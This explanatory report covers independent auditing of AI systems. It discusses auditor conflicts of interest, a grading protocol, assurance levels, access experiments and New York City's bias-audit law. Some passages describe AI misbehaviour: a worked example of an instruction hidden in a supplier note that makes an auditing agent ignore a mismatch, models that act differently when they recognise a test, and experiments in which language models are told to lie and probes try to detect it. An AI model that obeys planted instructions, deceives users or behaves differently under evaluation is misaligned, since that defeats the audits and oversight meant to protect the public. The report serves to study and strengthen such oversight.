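Neither organisation's funding rule removes its dependence on the companies for access. METR says that it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, and that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Donations could in principle pay for the tokens, but they can't get METR access to an unreleased model or internal records if the company refuses. A developer that disliked a report could decline to take part next time, or offer less access. A reviewer who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften a finding even when no money changes hands. METR says it will disclose, in the relevant reports, any conflict of interest that it can't remove, which helps readers but doesn't give METR a right to access. Raji and colleagues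 call the lack of access to data and systems the most significant weakness of AI auditing.

### Proposed safeguards

The simplest safeguard is disclosure of financial ties. For an AI auditor, a useful disclosure would cover fees, donors, free credits, shareholdings and the team's former employers. But readers must then decide how far to discount the findings, and most have no basis for doing so.

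Standard contract terms would do more to protect the auditor. For example, every contract might have to let the auditor publish its conclusion and bar the company from ending the contract because of a bad finding. An auditor who insisted on these terms wouldn't then lose the job to a rival willing to waive them. The industry has started to write common rules. AVERI helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, and some AVERI staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed and ambitious one for frontier audits. Raji and colleagues also propose a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available publicly or on approved request. That would make it harder for a company to commission several audits and mention only the best.

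A cooling-off period would make auditors wait, perhaps for a year, before taking a job at a company they had examined. This would reduce the influence of a possible job offer, but it might also deter some of the few qualified people. Rotating auditors involves a similar trade-off. A new lead audit partner may notice what the last one missed, and one study found more corrections to published accounts in the two years after a change. But the new partner also has to learn the business from scratch. Raji and colleagues describe the overall evidence on compulsory rotation as mixed.

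They also recommend accreditation, preferably by a professional body rather than through a government licence. Licences tend to reduce the supply of services, and several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for US accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. Accreditation has more force if an auditor can lose it. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from a food auditor who certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. But in Gujarat, auditors falsified readings on a large scale even though the regulator could withdraw their certificates and limited how long they could serve the same factory.

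The most ambitious proposal is an oversight board for AI auditors, like the PCAOB, which the US created for financial auditors after Enron. Raji and colleagues suggest that it could discipline auditors and decide whether to require auditor rotation or ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Brundage also wants it to be able to fine auditors, and to pay more than government salaries so it can hire people who understand frontier AI. One study found that PCAOB inspections improved the quality of financial audits by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. A board also comes closest to the re-checks in Gujarat, as long as its staff repeat some of the auditors' work and don't just read their paperwork.

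### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the yes-or-no test with grades. Their protocol covers audits that involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three dimensions. "Principal" is about who controls the auditor. "Substrate" is about whether the auditor's AI tools share components, such as the underlying model, with the system under audit. "Evidence" is about who could have altered the records without detection. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

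Their worked example is an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders with its invoices and delivery records and flags any mismatch. Suppose that a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the instruction makes the agent ignore a mismatch. The company's internal audit team checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using logs kept by the provider. The grades are as follows:

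- The audit gets 1 for principal, because the auditors are a separate team but have the same bosses.
- It gets 0 for substrate, because an instruction that fooled one agent would probably fool another from the same family.
- It gets 1 for evidence, because the agent can't edit the provider's logs but a human operator with access to the host could.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, min(1, 0, 1) = 0. Hiring an outside firm would raise the principal grade to 2, but the overall grade would still be 0 if that firm used the same model family. In the example, the outside firm uses a different vendor's model together with a fixed, rule-based program for the matching, and works from records that nobody can alter or fabricate undetected. That audit scores (2, 3, 3), for an overall grade of 2. To raise the overall grade to 3, a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, would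 have to appoint and pay the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of missed faults each arrangement would reveal. They assume that a second agent from the same model family catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. An internal team using the same model family would therefore reveal 0.099 × 0.60, or about 5.9%, of the missed faults that leave a trace in the logs. An outside firm using the same family reaches only 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records, while an internal team with different tools and well-protected records reaches at least 51.6%. On these figures, using different tools matters more than using an outside auditor. But the results follow from numbers the researchers chose, not from measurements. The 60% is especially doubtful given the case of Gujarat, where auditors had the equipment to measure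 pollution correctly but often reported different figures.

Using the lowest of the three scores as the overall grade prevents a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average, but it can also mislead. In the researchers' calculations, the internal team, which scores (1, 3, 3), does better than an audit that scores (2, 2, 2), even though the team's overall grade is lower. The researchers therefore want every report to publish all three scores.

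The protocol leaves out some of the ties described earlier. A company that narrows the scope or delays publication doesn't necessarily lose marks, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit shows only "well-attested irrelevance". METR is also hard to place on the principal scale, where a 2 means that the company engages and pays an outside organisation, and a 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor, with access rights that the auditor can enforce. METR takes no fee, but a 2 seems fairer because it enters by invitation and a company can still shut it out. Free tokens could matter too, because a reviewer who used a developer's model to analyse that same model would risk a low substrate grade.

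### Public examiners or private auditors

Government examiners with legal powers of entry need neither the company's fee nor its permission, but they may lack the skill to use those powers. Raji and colleagues judged in 2022 that AI oversight needed far more expertise, scale and agility than US agencies had. A bill that year would have added 75 staff to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to help close the gap. The Food and Drug Administration already had authority over medical AI, yet it had largely deferred to companies' own tests on limited, retrospective data. Although it was formally independent of the companies, it therefore depended on them for evidence.

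Private auditors can pay more and assemble a team faster. Brundage suggested to Kahn that a team might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety non-profit and a university. No single organisation would need all the skills, but each member would bring their own ties to the industry.

In Gujarat, private firms still took the measurements, but their reports became much more accurate once the companies being audited no longer chose or paid them and someone else checked their work. An AI regulator could likewise assign accredited private auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a separate team repeat part of their work. It would need a few experts as good as the auditors, but not enough to do every audit itself. It would also have to monitor the checkers, since Duflo and colleagues warn that they might eventually collude with the auditors.

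For frontier developers, the regulator would probably have to give up the random draw, because there are too few qualified auditors. Appointing one auditor for several years would give it time to learn the company's systems and keep up with new models. The auditor might grow too friendly with the company over that time, but the company couldn't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

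## How is an audit carried out, and how much must the auditor see?

An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator can still write a worthless report if they ask the wrong question or don't see enough to answer the right one. The steps of an audit are much the same for a hiring tool as for a frontier developer, and a bad decision is possible at each step.

### Terms, scope and criteria

An audit begins with a contract, called the engagement terms, that sets out the auditor's task, access, fee, deadline and right to publish. In AI, these terms usually vary from one contract to the next. Brundage and colleagues report that the public sometimes doesn't learn the assessor's name. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, offers a common minimum, but it may leave a lot out. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses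 recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does nothing about an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

A short deadline can damage an audit as much as a bad publication clause. If an audit lasts three weeks and the company takes a week to answer the first set of questions, the auditor will probably rely on whatever the company sent at the start.

The two sides also agree on the scope, meaning the systems, risks and period that the audit covers. For the retailer with the hiring software, a natural scope is last year's applications. But if the audit covers only applications that the software scored, it leaves out anyone whose application the software failed to read.

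Setting the scope is harder at a frontier developer, which runs many models at once. Brundage and colleagues describe versions made for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up, because an audit of the public chatbot can be accurate and still miss the company's riskiest system. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention that the outside researchers who investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, had to keep to seven pre-agreed questions and could not widen the scope.

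The auditor also needs criteria, and frontier AI has no generally accepted set that is detailed enough. Auditors therefore draw on laws, technical standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Relying on those commitments alone makes the audit easier to pass for a company that promises little. Another mistake is to choose the pass mark after seeing the results. An auditor who has calculated an impact ratio of 0.70 for a paying client may find reasons to set the threshold at 0.65 so that the client passes. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting pre-registration from science, where the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts.

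### Gathering and weighing the evidence

The auditor usually reads documents first, because they are needed to decide whom to interview and what to test. At the retailer, these might include the contract with the vendor, past changes to the cut-off score and complaints from applicants. At a frontier developer, they might include internal test results, incident reports and minutes of the meetings that approved a release. The easiest mistake is to read only what the company offers. Picking a past release at random and asking for every record behind it better shows how the company normally behaves. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

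*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical guide to interviews. It starts with a table of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. The auditor puts prepared questions to each group, including end users and affected communities as well as engineers and managers. The auditor also scores the system against a rubric of good practice and fills in a report template that includes recommendations. At the retailer, a recruiter might reveal that nobody opens low-scoring applications, although company policy requires it.

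Kim and colleagues tried the process on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They report that it found problems specific to each system. However, the researchers ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear whether other auditors would find the same things. (They call the process "assurance" and distinguish it from auditing, which they consider more punitive and more likely to happen after release.)

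Next, the auditor tests the system, either by repeating the company's own tests or by designing new ones. The version tested has to match the one the public uses, including its instructions, filters and tools, or the results may not apply. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to learn how much harm could result if the safeguards failed. The company should not see, keep or train on the test questions. An auditor can plant recognisable "canary" text among them so that it can later detect whether the company trained a model on them.

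Testing is also unreliable when the auditor doesn't try hard enough. Asking a model politely for help with a cyberattack and recording its refusal shows very little about what a determined attacker could get it to do. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Finally, the auditor has to weigh evidence that may conflict. Suppose a developer's policy requires the safety team to approve each release, the log shows one approval dated two days after the release, and a manager says the team had already agreed by phone. The auditor should give the log more weight than the manager's recollection, and should probably look for other late approvals before deciding how serious this one is. The auditor should not let nine good findings outweigh one very bad one, or conclude that there is no problem because three weeks of work found none.

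### From draft report to follow-up

The company should get a chance to correct factual errors and supply missing context before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues want this to happen at fixed points, with the company's objections recorded and, where appropriate, included in the final report. Arbitration would settle any remaining disagreements. Without such limits, a long exchange of "factual corrections" could soften a conclusion.

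If the company fixes a problem before the report is published, its users benefit, but the report should still mention the problem. Otherwise readers can't tell a company that had working safeguards from one that added them after the auditor noticed they were missing.

The content of a published report depends on who may remove what. A company with an unlimited veto can remove the most important evidence, and if it can delay publication indefinitely, the report may appear after the company has replaced the model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks for a time limit on redaction and would allow companies to redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. That list is still fairly long, and a company could redact a lot as "intellectual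 property". Where the public gets only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that it is fair.

After publication, someone has to check whether the company acted on the recommendations and whether the conclusion still holds. If the vendor updates the hiring software in March, an audit of last year's applications doesn't show how the updated software handles applications in April. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor examine slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover things that can change within hours. They want the audit's conclusion to expire when the conditions it depends on change, but they admit there is no agreement on how large that change must be.

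### What a usable report states

Brundage and colleagues list the basic contents of a report as its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and supporting documentation. They also want it to list anything the auditor excluded and the reason, such as a refusal of access. A reader deciding how much to rely on the report also needs to know about conflicts of interest, redactions and the date or event that ends its validity. For the invented audit of the retailer, the main entries might look like this:

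| Item | Possible entry | What readers may get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The retailer's use of the software on 700 applicants last year | They may think the result covers every employer that uses the software |
| Access | All scores and applications, but nothing inside the model | They may think the auditor looked for the cause of the gap |
| Methods | Selection rates by group, compared with the four-fifths rule | They cannot repeat the calculation or see what it left out |
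| Level of assurance | Limited, after two weeks' work on records from the retailer | They may treat a quick check as a thorough one |
| Findings | An impact ratio of 0.70 for women, below the threshold of 0.80 | They have only the auditor's overall verdict |
| Conflicts of interest | The retailer paid, and one auditor worked for the vendor until last year | They cannot judge whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient |
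| Redactions | The name of the company that supplied the underlying model, at the vendor's request | They may think they have the complete report |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the model or cut-off changes | They may rely on a result for software that no longer exists |

In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", a standard format for this kind of information. According to Goyal and colleagues, the cards are meant to standardise evaluations, and they include the auditor's level and type of access. A fixed format would make omissions easier to spot, because a reader who might not notice that a 60-page report never mentions access would notice an empty box with that heading. It would also help buyers compare two vendors' audits. But a card only records what the auditor chooses to put on it, so someone else still has to check that the entries are true.

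### AI Assurance Levels

The entry for assurance needs a common scale, or each auditor will decide what "thorough" means. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not necessarily mean that the safeguards are good.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines and sees | What can still escape | Estimated cost |
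|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly one system, through black-box access to several versions, with some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems and wider company practice, with partial access to model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the auditor's samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
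| AAL-3, high | Several years | All company activities, with white-box access to every model and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

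At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them and can conclude only that it found no obvious problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model being audited is the one in use. This should expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying.

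At AAL-3, the auditor drops most of that assumption, and the conclusion is very likely to be true. Someone other than the company also has to pay the fee. AAL-4 is for situations where even a well-resourced cheater must not succeed, such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon, but they were unsure of both dates.

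The scale's main weakness is that it combines time, access, scope and independence in one grade, although an audit can be strong in one and weak in another. It also ties greater confidence to deeper access, which makes sense for an audit of a whole company but not for every question an auditor might ask. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor's access helps in answering three specific questions.

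### Measuring a fairness gap

In each experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe had only the model's final output. Higher levels added the raw score behind that output and then the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

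The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between the rates at which a model gives a positive answer to two groups:

gap = |positive rate for group 1 − positive rate for group 2|

At the retailer, the software passed 30% of men and 21% of women, so the gap is |0.30 − 0.21| = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. (The impact ratio divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them.)

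The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding a gap between groups in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models and tested it on 253 others. For each model, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, along with the model's responses, and estimated the gap. The researchers scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the gap they had measured on 10,000 other data points.

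| Change in the auditor's resources | Fall in mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| More queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Deeper access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 is 10 percentage points, so extra queries could determine whether an estimate is useful. Deeper access helped much less. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no outputs were enough for an accurate estimate.

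This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs contain everything the auditor needs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. Suppose the retailer's auditor has no probe and simply compares the pass rates of 50 randomly chosen men and 50 randomly chosen women. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is:

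√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.087

That is almost as large as the gap of 0.09. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women it falls to about 0.009, so the auditor can be confident that the gap is real.

The result for computing power is less convincing. A probe's input grew with the number of queries, and the smallest probes had to pass 100 queries through layers only one neuron wide. Larger probes may therefore have done better partly because they avoided this bottleneck. An auditor who can collect thousands of outputs may not need a probe at all.

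### Catching a swapped answer

Outputs are enough for an audit only if they are genuine. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Similarly, if the retailer's auditor submitted a woman's application that the software would reject, the vendor could return the result for a similar application that the software had passed.

The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, they looked for a similar input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and used the model's response to that input as the fake. The probe had to distinguish fake responses from honest ones. Its AUROC score is the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

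In this experiment, the probe scored about 0.50 with only the model's yes-or-no output, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries, because a plausible yes or no contains no trace of the swap. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. This brought the average to about 0.69, which includes probes that learned from a single query per model. When the probe had access to more than the yes-or-no output, its performance improved with more queries, up to about 100.

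A real auditor might have other ways to catch the vendor, such as submitting the same application through the ordinary product and comparing the answers. But the cheating in the experiment was limited. The hidden layers were genuine readings for the wrong input, and a developer who also invented those readings might be harder to catch. When the researchers tried a cruder swap that did not match the model's confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection.

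### Detecting lies by language models

The third task tested whether the probe could detect when a language model was lying. The researchers used existing transcripts from four models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters). In each transcript, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. For example, Llama correctly called Bishkek the capital of Kyrgyzstan when told to be truthful, but described it as a kind of Kyrgyz food when told to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

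Deeper access helped most here, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers and about 0.06 when it did. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average across the four models. With only 100 transcripts, probe size mattered more, changing the score by 0.07 to 0.10 when the probe had access to one hidden layer.

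Whether more data could replace the hidden layer depended on the model. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

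In the column without hidden layers, the probe used the reply's text and a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts of this kind were more useful than 100 with a hidden layer. For Gemma the two sets were almost equally useful, and for Qwen the 100 with a hidden layer were far more useful. A rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore give an auditor of Qwen too little access.

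The high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tested them on three other kinds: the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after a user announced a harmful purpose, picked the wrong option on a multiple-choice question in similar circumstances, or misdescribed its own character. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new lies when the probe had access to hidden layers, and deeper access sometimes lowered it too.

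Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to deceive. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to how such a detector would perform in a real audit. More varied examples of lying might improve these detectors more than deeper access would.

All three experiments are simplified, and the first two use models with only a few hundred internal connections per layer. They are meant to show what is possible with certain resources, so a better method might achieve more with the same access. Still, they show that there is no single answer to how much access an auditor needs.

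### Why companies resist

BSA's objections to compulsory audits, about trade secrets, personal data and theft, also come up at frontier developers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to competitors. Commercially valuable details may also be relevant to safety. A description of how a company trained a model, for example, may help a competitor copy the model and help an auditor understand why it misbehaves. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

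In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for very broad access but accepts an exception for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals are allowed to see, which could exclude some of the few people qualified to do the work.

The security objection is strongest for model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. But refusing auditors doesn't remove the risk that outsiders will learn a model's secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people extracted training data from models, or trained other models on their outputs, with only ordinary black-box access.

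### Secure sites, embedded evaluators and restricted interfaces

Auditors can read sensitive material on the company's premises or work on devices that the company monitors. Brundage and colleagues compare such arrangements to mergers, where a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A company can also divide the material among several auditors, so that none of them sees all of it. But a company that controls the auditor's computer might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the work.

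A more ambitious form of audit embeds evaluators in the company for a longer period. The heads of several frontier developers called for this in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with a letter setting out conditions, including access equal to that of highly privileged employees, prompt and unfiltered communication with the board, and funding that continues even if the findings are unwelcome.

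Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another proposal under discussion was for employees to watch embedded evaluators at work. That would make leaks less likely, but it would undermine the private conversations with staff that the forum's letter also asks for, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a skipped safety check in front of a colleague.

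The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This seems a more reasonable protection, although it would stretch the small supply of qualified people and make it harder to compare companies.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Even full access for a few embedded teams would not meet every need. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators who see a lot with many more independent auditors who see less. The forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to wider outside access.

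Restricted interfaces, like the query system that OpenMined proposed to the NTIA, could serve that larger group, because the auditor gets back only the results of a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software and secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the company. So far they have tried it only with small models that were not in public use. Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a company prove a specific claim about its model without revealing the model, but it still takes too much computing power to use at scale.

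The lie-detection experiment suggests what such an interface might provide. The probe received only a summary of 256 numbers per layer, averaged over the reply, rather than a model's weights or a full hidden layer of between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers. For familiar kinds of lie, one such summary gave most of the benefit of deeper access. A company could plausibly offer that much to many auditors without handing over the model, as long as someone else could verify that the summaries were genuine.

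A fixed interface is less useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. An auditor investigating an unexpected behaviour may need to retrain the model, read internal messages or question the people who built it, and no list of permitted queries will cover all of that. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power that each audit task requires. The retailer's bias audit might need several thousand application records and no access to the model's internals. An audit of whether a frontier model deceives its users would need access to at least one hidden layer and examples of many kinds of lie.

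## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Few employers have published an audit, and state auditors concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. Yet these should be among the easiest AI audits to get right, because the calculation is simple, employers already hold most of the records, and the auditor doesn't need to see inside the model.

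### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help an employer choose people for jobs or promotions. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules written by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a tool does this if the employer does any of the following:

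- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The audit requirement covers software used for early screening as well as for the final decision, according to the official FAQ, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

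An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Either the employer or the vendor can hire the auditor. The law therefore rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest but allows the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

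The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website or link to one. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and can be a general statement on the employer's careers page.

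The notice must explain how to request an accommodation, for example for a disability, but Wright and colleagues point out that an employer doesn't have to offer another selection process unless some other law requires one. Without such a law, an applicant who objects to the tool can only decline to apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates applicants' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

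Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the possible total is unclear. If each tool counts as one violation, a year of non-compliance would cost at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 per tool. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144 itself, which leaves enforcement to the department, and the department has mostly waited for complaints.

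### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose the software passes 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives women an impact ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, below the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 doesn't adopt that rule of thumb or any other pass mark, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.20, and keep using the software. According to the department's FAQ, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, but federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

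The auditor also has to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, which is one of the law's better features. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the software passes 40 people from each of the first three groups and 28 Black women. The ratios for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole are both 0.34 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85, which looks acceptable, but the ratio for Black women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. An auditor who checked only sex and race separately would miss this. However, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law doesn't require any figures on age or disability.

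Some software scores applicants without passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score for the whole sample. This can give a misleading picture of how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

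### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every bias audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city had no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Some companies had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. They concluded that the audits were inadequate evaluations of bias, partly because of missing demographic data.

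Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and the rules forbid auditors to guess. The law requires only that the summary state how many such people there were, though including them could change the result considerably. Suppose an audit covers 500 men, of whom 200 passed (40%), and 500 women, of whom 170 passed (34%), for an impact ratio of 0.85. Another 200 people didn't state their sex, and 40 of them passed. If they were all women, the true rate for women would be 210 ÷ 700 = 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If half were women and the two halves passed at the same rate, the ratio would be about 0.86. The auditor can't tell which is closer to the truth. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule.

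Pooled data can also hide a disparity at one employer. An auditor may combine the records of several employers that use the same software, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose a retailer's software passes 40% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. Other employers contribute 4,500 men and 4,500 women, with 40% of each passing. In the pool, 40% of men and 38% of women passed, so the ratio is 0.95. The retailer can publish that figure, and a woman who applies there has no way to learn that the retailer's own ratio is 0.50.

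Pooling has a legitimate use, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable estimate. Publishing each employer's result beside the pooled one would keep most of the benefit. The rules also let an auditor use test data, which doesn't come from real use of the tool, when there is too little historical data. The department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from and why the auditor used it. It also allows employers to limit the period or region that an audit covers, as long as the summary says so, which means an employer can choose a good year and leave out a bad one.

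### Why nobody can count the missing audits

In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of the law began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it used no such software or had decided that its software fell outside the definition. Others might not have heard of the law, might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have decided that publishing a completed audit was too risky. The students could also have missed a badly placed report or a notice sent by email. Some of these cases would be lawful and others wouldn't, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance",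 a state in which a missing audit can't count as evidence of a breach.

The definition gives employers a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. Suppose two companies use identical software to help decide whom to interview. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a writing sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't. No applicant could see this difference, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it isn't covered.

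Employers also have reasons to interpret the definition in their own favor. A published ratio of 0.60 might help someone bring a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. No federal body has promised to protect employers whose audits reveal a problem, so an employer that audits honestly could end up worse off than one that did no audit.

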